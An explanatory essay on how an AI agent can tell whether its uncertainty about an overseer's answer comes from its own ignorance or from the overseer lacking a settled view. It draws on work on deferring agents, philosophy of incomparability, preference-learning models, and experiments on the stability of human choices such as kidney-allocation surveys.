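# Telling an AI's ignorance of its overseer's view from the overseer's lack of a settled view

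## Two reasons an AI may fail to predict its overseer

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf, and they often act on a guess about what that person would say. An agent's overseer is the person whose answers it seeks, predicts or defers to. Sometimes the agent's guess is no better than a coin toss. This may be because the overseer has a view that the agent has not learned, or because the overseer has no settled view, and the agent's prediction can look the same in both cases.

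Suppose an assistant handles correspondence for the director of a small charity. It has to work out whether it may accept meetings on Sundays and whether the annual report should open with a photograph, and it puts the chance that she would say "yes" at 50% for each. The director never works on Sundays and would say so whenever asked, but the assistant has never seen her turn down a Sunday invitation. Her answer about the photograph would change from day to day, and she would not much want to defend either answer.

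Her answer about Sundays is settled, meaning that she would give it again, and stand by it, if asked an equivalent question. The agent's 50% for Sundays therefore reflects ignorance: the overseer has a settled answer that the agent doesn't know, and the agent could learn it by asking her one question. She has no settled answer about the photograph at the time she is asked. Because of this indeterminacy in her own view, the agent's 50% for the photograph may already be the best forecast anyone could make.

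### Why agents predict instead of asking

The problem arises whenever designers want an agent to be cautious without constantly interrupting someone. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case among the world-models it finds likely. It defers to a human mentor when, under a sampled guess about the world and the mentor, it expects clearly more reward from deferring than from its own cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's expected reward comes to at least match the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls towards zero.

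*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proved a related result for agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations, in settings where some mistakes can't be made up for later. In its model, every time step has one "correct" action, which the agent sees whenever it asks. The Sunday question fits this model, but the photograph question doesn't, because the director would give a reply but wouldn't stand by it. Cohen and Hutter allow for a mentor who chooses partly at random, which is closer to the photograph case, but their agent decides whether to defer based on expected reward, not on whether the mentor has made up their mind.

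Questions also take up the overseer's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who runs several agents at once and is only intermittently available, so a question stays pending until the person gets to it. Meanwhile, the agent may find the missing requirement in existing records. In the model, there is always a requirement to find.

Paul Christiano, known for work on training AI from human feedback, proposed a way to reduce human effort further in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs a human judgment, it flips a coin that comes up heads perhaps once in 100,000 times. On heads, it consults the person. On tails, it acts on its prediction of what the person would have said if the coin had come up heads. One person can then oversee many machines, and can spend hours on a judgment that a machine needs in seconds. In *Counterfactual Human Oversight*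 (2023), a Future of Life Institute grant summary, Christiano explained that he wanted this because real human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI grows more capable. The summary names incorrect prediction of the operator as the error to guard against.

Christiano argues on Arbital that, with a strong predictor, any failure of such a system is either a failure of the predictor or one that would also have happened under real human oversight. This works well for the Sundays example. In the photograph example, "what she would have said" does not pick out a single answer, so a predictor could predict her likely replies perfectly and still leave the system with nothing to follow.

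### Three kinds of unsettled answer

An overseer can lack a settled answer in at least three ways. The mildest is near-indifference, where the options are almost equally good to the overseer, who loses little by either. An example is a commuter choosing between the 9.00 and 9.05 trains at the same fare. The second is incomparability, where the overseer ranks neither option above the other but does not regard them as equal. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) gives the example of choosing between a Sunday afternoon in a museum and one spent hiking in the woods. The third is an unformed view, which the overseer has not yet worked out but could, with time, information or examples. An example is a homeowner who is asked to choose a paint colour before any samples have arrived.

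The commuter and the undecided walker may both shrug, but a small improvement to one option tells them apart. If the fare for the 9.05 drops by two pounds, the commuter takes that train, whereas the walker may well be as undecided as before even if the museum visit comes with a free coffee. *Hard Choices*, a later article by the philosopher Ruth Chang, explains the logic using a lemon sorbet and an apple pie. If a diner found the two equally tasty, anything tastier than the pie would also be tastier than the sorbet. So if whipped cream makes the pie tastier and the diner still does not prefer it to the sorbet, the diner cannot have found the original desserts equally tasty. The improvement must be big enough for the diner to notice, and Chang allows more cream and some cinnamon to ensure this. Leonard Savage had used related premises in 1954 as a behavioural test for telling preference from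 indifference.

Philosophers disagree about what the test uncovers. Some, whom Chang calls epistemicists, hold that one option must be better or the two must be equal, and that the person does not know which. Others hold that no comparison exists, or that "better than" is too vague to apply. Chang thinks the options are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls all such options incommensurable and reserves "incomparable" for those with no positive value relation between them. An agent can mostly use the broad sense given above, which is neutral between parity and strict incomparability.

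The epistemicist reading matters more, because it treats apparent incomparability as a view the person hasn't yet formed. The small-improvement test doesn't help here, since someone choosing between two jobs without having read either contract will also be unmoved by an extra £100. Chang replies that the diner in the dessert case has tasted both desserts and is the authority on which tastes better to them right now. That is convincing for desserts but less so for careers, where Chang has to argue that people can be practically certain that neither option is better and that the two are not equal. An agent that cannot tell which reading applies can at least find out whether more time or information changes the person's answer.

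When an overseer has not yet formed a view, it is unclear whether extra time uncovers preferences she already has or helps create them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a designer who could in principle write down their own preferences but, with almost no time to do so, is uncertain which description is correct. The paper calls this "specification uncertainty" and assumes that the preferences already exist. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites psychological research by Lichtenstein and Slovic suggesting that people often construct their preferences while someone is eliciting them, and that the method of elicitation affects the result. If so, an agent that shows the director two drafts of the annual report may be helping to form her view as well as learning it.

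A lapse, by contrast, is a wrong or random answer that comes from inattention, fatigue or misreading, whatever the overseer's view. The director might approve a Sunday meeting because she read "Saturday". She would correct the mistake at once if shown it, as one would expect of someone with a settled answer. But an agent that sees only a "no" last month and a "yes" today can't know this, and could easily conclude that she has changed her mind or never had a view.

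### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine learning has standard terms for two kinds of uncertainty that seem to fit this problem. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing predicted. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as about which side of a coin will land up, but a dictionary settles the meaning of the word. They add that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to an agent that must decide at once. It matters when the agent can wait or can reduce its uncertainty, and an agent with an overseer to consult can do both.

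An agent can distinguish its own ignorance of the overseer's view from the overseer's lack of a settled view by holding several models of the overseer instead of one. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that works this way. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns to that action, and asks the overseer with the remaining probability.

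Suppose the imitator has two leading models of the director. On the Sunday question, one model gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the other gives "no" a probability of 1. The lowest probability for each answer is 0, so the whole probability is left over and the imitator is certain to ask. On the photograph question, both models give "yes" and "no" 50% each. The lowest probabilities add up to 1, so the imitator never asks and instead picks an answer at random on her behalf. A plain average of the models would give 50% for each answer on both questions, but the questions differ in the spread between the models, which a variance formula can measure.

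A coin toss is sometimes the right choice. In the paper's toy example, the imitator learns from a travel agent who picks restaurant features for fussy clients and deliberately varies the picks because many of the clients want variety. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator needed an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. The director doesn't want variety, so a coin toss would copy her wavering when half an hour with two drafts might have ended it.

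The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fits poorly here. An overseer's unformed view looks aleatoric to the AI, since no number of the overseer's past replies will predict the next one. Yet the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge in the overseer, who may resolve it by thinking. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves find the word "reducible" blurry, because what counts as reducible depends on how one sets up the problem. For example, two classes that overlap on one measured feature may separate cleanly once the learner records another.

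The same holds for people. The director might say yes to the photograph whenever she has just read a donor's letter. An agent that kept track of the letters could predict her answers very well, even though her view is unsettled. Someone who always picks the first option on a list is also predictable without having a settled view. Lapses, on the other hand, add randomness to answers even when the overseer's view is firm. So neither low nor high aleatoric uncertainty proves whether the overseer has a settled view.

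### What choice rates leave open

One might hope to read the overseer's state from the rate at which they choose each option. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference in value between two options into a probability of choosing one. Developers commonly use it to train language models on human comparisons. With a parameter for carefulness it reads

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·d))

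where p is the probability of choosing the first option, d is how much more that option is worth to the person, and b is how carefully the person chooses. As *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains, setting b to 0 gives someone who picks at random, while a very large b gives someone who always takes the better option.

The formula uses only the product of b and d. A careful person with a weak preference might have b = 1 and d = 0.4, while a careless person with a strong preference might have b = 0.2 and d = 2, and both would choose the better option 60% of the time because the product is 0.4 in each case. In general, as *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) notes in equivalent terms, multiplying every value by some positive number and dividing carefulness by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. An agent that assumes b = 1 for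 the careless person will infer a preference a fifth of its real size. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* finds that overestimating carefulness is particularly harmful when a system infers what people value.

Lapses make the problem worse. Someone with a completely firm view who answers at random four times out of five is right on the remaining fifth of occasions and on half of the random ones, which again comes to 60%.

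There are partial remedies. *The Missing Coefficients* fixes the unit of value by making a person's weights on different qualities add up to 1, so a single carefulness parameter can be estimated from sufficiently varied choices. If carefulness is constant, the agent can compare the strength of preferences across questions. For example, a preference that someone follows 90% of the time is more than five times as strong as one they follow 60% of the time. Researchers have also estimated carefulness directly, using practice questions for which they knew the values in advance, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* judges this infeasible for most tasks.

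But carefulness is probably not constant. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) separates comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", where the difference in value is large but takes effort to see. Xing replaces b with a level of attention that can vary between comparisons. Any set of values that agrees with the majority choice on each pair can then fit the observed rates exactly, given a suitable level of attention for each pair. If people may also have default leanings, such as towards a familiar format, any set of values can fit. Collecting more answers of the same kind does not help to identify the right values.

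A fitted model can get the order of preferences wrong as well as their size. In one of Xing's examples, three options are worth 2, 1 and 0. The person attends five times as closely when comparing the lower two as when comparing the upper two, and ten times as closely as when comparing the best with the worst. The majority choice is right for every pair, but the fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks the middle option first.

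The small-improvement test has the same problem when an agent's only evidence is choices. Suppose a diner picks pie with cream over plain pie 95% of the time, and splits evenly between plain pie and sorbet. If the diner valued all the desserts on one scale and always chose with equal care, they would also pick pie with cream over sorbet 95% of the time. If they split evenly instead, at least one of those assumptions is wrong. But the diner may find pie and sorbet incomparable, or may pay attention when comparing two pies and hardly any when comparing a pie with a sorbet, and either would produce the same choice rates.

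Xing did find a related pattern in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The preferences ran in loops, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Sampling noise could not explain the extent of these loops, and no single scale of value could reproduce it. Uneven attention would explain the loops, but differences in taste might also produce them, since the votes come from many people.

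Researchers have therefore turned to other signs: whether a person's answer changes when the question is repeated or reworded, whether they decline to choose when allowed to, how long they take to answer, and how confident they say they are.

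## Kidney-allocation questions asked again over two weeks

The most direct way to find out whether people would repeat an answer is to ask them again. Test-retest stability is the share of repeated questions on which a person gives the same answer. For moral questions, some of the fullest evidence comes from researchers at Duke University and their colleagues, who study how people decide which patient should get a donated kidney. Hospitals face this choice because there are more patients than kidneys, and they already use software to help match kidneys with patients.

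### How often people changed their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), showed people two fictional patients at a time and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 comparisons in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session. The patients sometimes swapped sides of the screen and the facts about them appeared in a new order, to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, each of whom answered at least 300 questions.

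In the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed. On three comparisons that divided the participants, they gave their usual answer 86–88% of the time. Some people always gave the same answer to these, and others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six comparisons.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with far more people. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of these gave valid answers in at least three of the five planned sessions. Sessions took about 22 minutes and were about 45 hours apart on average. Each session again had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, so people who completed three to five sessions saw each of them six to ten times.

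The researchers described each patient by eight features, such as life years gained and years on the waiting list, and set the difficulty of the repeated comparisons by the number of trade-offs. In the two easiest, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In the next two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were the same for both. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. In one of the middle pairs, one patient is obese, does not drink, and has no children and no convictions for violent crime. The other is of normal weight, has one drink a day, and has three dependent children and two convictions. Both would gain ten years of life, and both have waited five years.

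On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and least often on the two easiest comparisons. They were members of the public judging fictional patients, and the one-third who stayed for at least three sessions were probably more conscientious than the rest. The rates may therefore not apply to doctors, or to an overseer answering questions about her own affairs.

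Both teams measure "response stability", the number of times a person gave their usual answer to a comparison divided by the number of times they saw it. Choosing the same patient nine times out of ten gives 0.9, and the lowest possible value is 0.5. This measure makes people look steadier than they would to an agent that asks twice. If someone departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, two successive answers will differ 32% of the time (0.2 × 0.8, doubled because either answer could be the unusual one). Someone who tossed a coin every time would still end up with a "usual" answer by luck, and would depart from it about 34% of the time over six askings and about 38% over ten. A 20% rate is therefore more than half the rate that coin tossing would produce.

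### Slips and close calls

A changed answer could be a lapse. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues checked for stray clicks by adding a window that named the chosen patient and offered a button to go back. People used the button in under 2% of trials, so stray clicks are an unlikely explanation. However, someone who had misread a number would have had no reason to go back.

Participants departed from their usual answer only 1% of the time on the easy comparisons, which limits how much careless answering can explain. If a lapse means picking a patient at random, half of all lapses will land on the usual answer, so a 1% departure rate implies lapses on about 2% of questions. At that rate, lapses would explain only about one of the 12–14 percentage points of departures on the divisive comparisons. Misreading is harder to rule out, because one misread number can change a close decision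 without changing an easy one. Lapses may also have been more common among Keswani and colleagues' participants, who departed from their usual answer 6% of the time even on the comparison they answered most consistently.

Haste does not seem to be the cause either. When Boerstler and colleagues kept only answers that took at least nine seconds, stability stayed about the same (92%, against 93% for all answers). On each of the three divisive comparisons, people took a median of eight seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and six over answers that matched it.

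Participants changed their answers most often when the two patients were nearly equal by the participants' own standards. Boerstler and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then added up a score for each patient. On the divisive comparisons, answers were more stable when the scores were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54). The number of features on which the patients differed mattered much less. In one comparison, the patients differed on all five features in the study, and participants still gave their usual answer 99% of the time.

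In a regression with three predictors, Keswani and colleagues found that responses were less stable on comparisons that were close for the person, on comparisons that took the person longer, and among people who relied on more features. They measured reliance on more features by entropy, which is about 0.69 for someone who relies equally on two features and about 2.08 for someone who relies equally on all eight. With a coefficient of −0.117, the regression predicts that the second person's stability will be about 16 percentage points lower, other things being equal.

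They conclude that instability is not just "random noise", since it is related to how people were deciding. But ordinary noise would produce much the same pattern, because someone who weighs patients in a fixed way, with a small random error each time, will change their answer mainly on close calls. The results do count against errors being equally common on easy and hard questions.

The measure of closeness also has a weakness, because a careless person's estimated weights come out small, which makes every comparison look close for them. Keswani and colleagues' formula uses these weights unscaled. Boerstler and colleagues scaled each person's weights to the same overall size, which removes most of this problem, and still found that people wavered on close comparisons.

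### When the answer changes but the rule does not

So far, the evidence concerns single questions. Keswani and colleagues also wanted to know whether people's way of deciding changed, which they call model stability. They first fitted a logistic regression to a participant's 60 answers from one session, which gives a rule for predicting whom that person would choose. They did the same for each other session. They then applied the rules from two sessions to 10,000 randomly generated comparisons, counted how often the predictions matched, and corrected for matches that would occur by chance:

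model stability = (observed matches − chance matches) / (1 − chance matches)

If the two rules match on 85% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7.

A person's answers can change while the rule behind them stays the same. Suppose a participant gives a patient two points for each dependent child, subtracts three for each conviction, and ignores everything else. In the pair described above, the childless patient scores 0 and the parent of three scores 6 − 6 = 0, so the participant may choose one on Monday and the other on Wednesday. Most other comparisons in the session won't be ties, so the fitted rules for the two days will still look alike. An agent that learned this rule could predict which questions the participant would waver on, but not the answers to those questions.

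A participant's answer can also stay the same while the rule behind it changes. In one of the easiest comparisons, one patient would gain 20 years of life and has waited seven years, while the other would gain 10 and has waited five. A participant who cares most about life years in one session and most about waiting time in the next will choose the first patient both times, so the answer will look settled. But an agent that relied on the old rule would go wrong when one patient in a new pair would gain more years of life and the other had waited longer.

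Fitted rules also differ because 60 answers are too few to pin a rule down. Boerstler and colleagues showed this by generating answers from a fixed rule. In the second study, the rule chose the patient who had waited longer, then broke ties by the number of elderly dependents, then by further criteria in a set order. Models fitted to different sessions of these perfectly consistent answers agreed on only about 88% of comparisons, while models fitted to different sessions of a real person's answers agreed on 80–81%. More than half of the disagreement between real people's models would therefore have appeared even if those people had been as consistent as the rule.

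Models of different people agreed on 73–75% of comparisons, which suggests that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. This comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they are, because Boerstler and colleagues fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, which left less fitting error than using a single session.

Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

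| Repeated answers | Fitted rule | People | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few at the start, and fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More at the start, then fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Most of all, with shifting weights |

A median split labels about half of the participants "unstable" however steady they all are, so the count of 153 in the last row is not an estimate of how many people lack settled views. The two measures are also correlated (0.65), and some of that correlation is probably an artefact, since erratic answers produce erratic fitted rules. The 49 and 55 people in the middle rows are the most informative, because they show that a person can be stable on one measure and unstable on the other.

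### How well a model can predict people who waver

Some groups were much harder to predict than others. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When they trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was only five points, but the error rate was higher in every group.

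Better training could not remove all of these errors. If a participant departs from their usual answer to a comparison 20% of the time, and nothing the predictor can see explains when, even the best possible predictor will be wrong on that comparison 20% of the time. That part of the error reflects the participant's inconsistency, not the agent's ignorance. An agent that mistook it for ignorance might keep asking for more examples that would not help.

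The researchers also trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, the model's errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four cases, and the fourth fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The increase was smaller in the other groups. If people had a fixed rule and made random errors at a constant rate, the model's error rate would be high but flat. An increase suggests their rule was changing, although they may also have become more careless as the study went on.

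### Noise, fatigue, or a change of mind

The two groups with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have been tired and looked only at what mattered most to them to finish sooner. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, moving from a complicated view to a simpler one. An AI meant to follow these people's preferences should arguably ignore the change in the first case and adopt it in the second.

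A questionnaire at the end of the fifth session leaves both explanations open. People with stable answers rated more features as important than their choices reflected. They may still have held the broader view but been too tired to apply it. They may also have wanted to seem thorough, or not known how they were deciding.

The groups with unstable answers are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a view yet, in which case Keswani and colleagues suggest showing them more cases and following the view they eventually reach. Or they may prefer to think about each case anew, given what is at stake, in which case an AI could follow their current preferences and point out where their answers conflict.

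Someone who changes their answer from "yes" to "no" for a good reason should say "no" again when asked a third time, whereas someone with no settled answer could easily go back to "yes". Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested this with six dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked the same people three times, six to eight days apart. Between the first two rounds, an average of 14% of people switched sides on a dilemma, with a range of 8–20% across the six. The changes did not generally last. People who had reversed their answer to a dilemma once had about five times the odds of reversing it again in the third round.

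Only about 19% of the reversals came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong warn that people often misjudge why they decide as they do, and that some reversals may be measurement error. Dilemmas about killing are also unusual questions, but Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found similar stability in answers to two questionnaires about broader moral concerns.

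Lasting changes of mind therefore probably explain only a minority of changed answers over a few weeks. A person who goes back and forth may be careless, undecided between two evenly matched options, or still forming a view. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the causes are "difficult to decipher at an individual level, even with longitudinal choice data", and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

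### What reasons add

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews in which 20 people talked through their decisions about kidney patients. Four of them changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were explaining their views. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, but when faced with two particular patients, began to treat working hours as a sign of how good life would be after the transplant. In a survey, this change would have looked like inconsistency, but the explanation suggests that the participant was still forming a view.

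On another pair, the same participant said that "the positives and negatives cancel each other out" and chose whoever had waited longer. That sounds like a tie that more thought might not have broken. Four other participants said they needed more information about the patients to make a firm judgment. Repeating the question would achieve little for them, because they might fill in the missing facts differently each time.

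An interviewer who asks why working hours matter may help create the participant's view. The end-of-study questionnaire and the sacrifice dilemmas also suggest that people's accounts of their decisions are only a rough guide to how they decide. Interviews cost more than surveys, so Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short discussions to a survey instead of replacing it with interviews.

An easier option is to show a participant two of their own conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. A participant who had misread a number could correct the mistake immediately, and one who found the patients evenly matched could say so.

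## Experiments that let people decline to choose

In the kidney surveys about stability, participants had to pick one of two patients. Those who changed their answers could have been nearly indifferent, been unable to compare the patients, made a mistake, or wanted to let chance decide. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have let participants pay for a coin flip, say that they can't rank the options, tick several options at once, or put the decision off.

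Someone who is nearly indifferent has no reason to pay to avoid a choice. Someone who can't compare the options might pay for more time or to have somebody else decide. A person who wants chance to decide will vary their answers even when they know the question is being repeated. A person with a firm view who occasionally slips should mostly give the same answer three times in a row.

### The same gamble three times in a row

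Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between gambles that depended on the roll of a four-sided die. The gambles paid in tokens, and 20 tokens were worth a dollar. In some questions one gamble was plainly better. In one of these, the first gamble paid 98 tokens whatever the roll and the second paid 103. In four "hard" questions neither gamble was the obvious choice. In one of these, the first gamble paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two.

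In the first part of the session, students answered ten questions in this form three times each, with the repeats spread out and unannounced, and 90% changed their answer to at least one. Later, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, after the researchers told them about the repetition, and 71% still changed at least one answer. Between 33% and 48% of students changed their answer on each hard question, compared with no more than 6% on any of the others.

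Forgetting is unlikely to explain the changed answers, because students were told about the repeats and had made their previous choice only seconds earlier. Their mood and information had little time to change either. Stray clicks should have affected the easy questions as well. A student who misjudged which gamble suited them would probably have repeated the mistake. Students took a median of seven seconds over a hard question the first time and two seconds each time it was immediately repeated, about as long as they needed to repeat an obvious choice, so they don't seem to have worked out the answer afresh. Agranov and Ortoleva concede that their results can't rule out preferences that fluctuate from moment to moment, even when a person knows that the question is the same.

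Near-indifference doesn't explain the pattern well. In one question, the average payouts of the two gambles differed by only half a token, but one gamble could never pay less than the other. Only 6% of students changed their answers in the first part. In the hard question described above, the averages differed by 7.25 tokens, and 39% changed their answers. The difference between hard and easy questions remained large after Agranov and Ortoleva allowed for each student's attitude to risk, although they estimated that attitude from a single investment task.

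The students may have been randomising on purpose. The researchers paid each student for one round, drawn at random, so a student who picked the first gamble twice and the second once had in effect chosen a mixture of the two. Under standard expected utility theory, a mixture is never better than the better of its parts, but some other theories allow for hedging. In Agranov and Ortoleva's example of such a theory, a person has several ways of valuing money and judges each gamble by whichever way gives it the lowest value. Suppose the first gamble is worth $4 valued one way and $2 valued another, while the second is worth $2 and $4. The person then values each gamble at $2. An even mixture is worth more than $2 both ways, perhaps $2.80, so the person prefers it to either gamble. On this theory, people randomise because they have no single scale of value, which is also a common explanation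 of incomparability.

Each question also appeared once in the first part with a third option, which was to pay one token for the computer to flip a coin between the gambles. Twenty-nine percent of students took this option at least once, mainly on hard questions. This is further evidence against simple indifference, though not all of these choices can have been deliberate hedging, because 4% of students paid for a coin flip on a question where one gamble was at least as good on every roll.

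In a questionnaire afterwards, most of those who had varied their answers to the announced repeats said they had done so on purpose. Of the 52 whose replies the coders agreed on how to classify, 41 said they had varied their answers deliberately, six said they had changed their minds, and only one mentioned indifference. One student wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options." But varying one's answers can't raise average winnings above those from always taking the gamble with the higher average. Some students may have been spreading their bets out of habit.

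The behaviour also occurs with larger stakes and in choices that are not gambles. Half of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology varied their answers to one of the hard questions when the stakes were ten times higher. In another experiment, 57 students chose between $13 each for themselves and two strangers, and $17 for themselves with $27 for one stranger and $1 for the other. They knew they would answer three times in a row, and 42% varied their answers.

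### Saying "I don't know"

A more direct approach is to let people say that they can't rank the options, but the experimenter must then decide what happens when they do. If the experimenter tosses a coin whenever a participant says "I don't know", people who like randomising will say it too. If the answer has no consequences, participants have little reason to answer carefully.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) avoided this problem in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*. Their main sample was 639 people recruited online, who compared gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know how they ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to estimate each person's preferences. If one of these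 rankings was drawn for payment, the person received the gamble they would prefer, according to the estimate, from a question they had never seen. The researchers left "I don't know" answers out of the estimate.

Participants therefore had a reason to answer when they were sure and hold back when they weren't, since a careless ranking might get them a gamble they disliked. One weakness of the method is that participants saw only a rough description of the procedure and might have tried to outwit it. Nielsen and Rigotti found little sign that they did, though they do not claim that honest answers are best whatever a participant believes about the procedure. An agent that learns from its overseer's answers could make a similar offer by promising not to draw conclusions from any question the overseer skips.

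Participants said "I don't know" in only about 3% of comparisons. Thirty-nine percent said it at least once, and those who did said it an average of 3.3 times in 50 questions.

Several checks suggest that people distinguished not knowing from indifference. When the researchers asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. In a follow-up with 200 new participants, the researchers hid some of the payouts. When both gambles paid $14 for one outcome and the same hidden amount for the other, 93% ranked them the same. When the hidden amounts were different, 36% said they didn't know, although 51% still ranked the gambles the same. About half said they didn't know when the payouts appeared as convoluted sums.

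The gambles that people couldn't rank also tended to be less alike than those they ranked equally. Nielsen and Rigotti plotted each gamble by its two payouts and measured its distance from the one it was compared with. For comparisons with the $14-or-$2 gamble, the average distance was 9.2 when people said they didn't know and 6.0 when they ranked the gambles equally. We would expect this if people found the gambles incomparable, since choosing between very different options means weighing a large gain in one respect against a large loss in another.

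If someone can't rank a new gamble against a familiar one, they shouldn't prefer the familiar gamble to an improved version of the new one. When participants strictly ranked the familiar gamble against the improved one, 87% of their rankings favored the improved one. This further check is of limited use because the same rule holds for gambles that people ranked as equal, where the figure was 89%. The small-improvement test depends on how often people still can't rank the improved gamble, and a count of strict rankings leaves those cases out.

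"I don't know" can also mean that the person lacks facts. About 47% of the main sample were unsure how likely a verb was, yet they were only slightly more likely than the others to say at least once that they couldn't rank two gambles (43% against 36%). When the researchers told new participants the exact probability, 37% still said so at least once. Better information about the odds would have changed little for these people, who probably had trouble deciding how much risk to take. In the follow-up with hidden payouts, however, 76% gave this answer at least once. An agent whose overseer says "I don't know" therefore has reason to ask whether the overseer needs more facts or has them and still can't decide.

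Everyone in the main sample also answered the same questions without the "same" and "don't know" options. When they had to choose, participants reversed 14% of the strict rankings they had given when free not to. Almost all of them (95%) reversed at least one ranking, and 98% either reversed one or had said "I don't know" at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that people have gaps in their preferences that they are not aware of, and that the reversals reveal these gaps. In support, they note that more people reversed on the questions where more people said they didn't know, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two gambles used as points of comparison.

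The 98% figure is weak evidence. The average participant gave about 45 strict rankings, and someone with an independent 6% chance of reversing each one would have a 94% chance of reversing at least one (1 − 0.94⁴⁵). Occasional noise could therefore put nearly everyone in this group. Noise could also explain the correlations, as well as the wavering over close calls in the kidney surveys. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't distinguish reversals caused by incomplete preferences from random choice. The 39% figure is more reliable, though it leaves out anyone who lacked a ranking without realising it.

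Forcing people to choose also made their answers less coherent. In the forced version, 4.0% of choices created a loop of preferences like those in the Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 1.7% of strict rankings in the free version. Part of this gap arises because people in the free version could skip the questions they found hardest. But an agent that always insists on an answer will collect more contradictory answers, and may try to explain them with a complicated theory of what its overseer wants.

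### Paying to put off a decision

Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, inferred indecision from people's behaviour, without asking them to report it. Participants at the University of St Andrews saw 50 menus of two to four options. Each option was a pair of £10 gift cards for shops, cafés or restaurants. Participants could tick as many options as they liked, and one of the two groups could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

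Every participant started with £2.40, and at the end a random draw picked one menu to count. Those who had deferred on that menu chose then and lost 30p. Those who had ticked some of the options could take one of them at no cost, but lost £1.20 if they now wanted something else. Those who had ticked every option kept the full amount and received one of the options at random. Deferring therefore cost less than changing a choice, but it brought no new information about the gift cards.

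Suppose a menu offers only a bookshop pair and a coffee-shop pair. A participant who likes them equally can tick both, while one who can't decide between them can defer. Gerasimou turns this into a rule for people who choose only when some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu. Such a person is indifferent between two options if they tick both or neither whenever both are available, and tick both when nothing better is available. They are undecided between the two if they never tick either one while the other is available.

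Other people may tick everything that isn't clearly worse than something else. They never defer, so they tick options they like equally and also options they can't compare. The sign of indecision in these people is a reversal, where someone ticks the books but not the coffee on one menu, then ticks the coffee on another menu that also includes the books. Gerasimou notes that this sign is less reliable, because someone with no indifference could make the same choices.

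After excluding nine people who always deferred or always ticked everything, Gerasimou checked how closely each remaining person's answers matched a complete ranking and each of the two kinds of incomplete ranking. Answers counted as a good fit if they mismatched on no more than 10% of the decisions, or about five of the 50. In the summary released with the data under the same title, Gerasimou (2026) reports that complete preferences best explained 33% of participants and incomplete preferences 22%. The other 45% fitted none of the models well.

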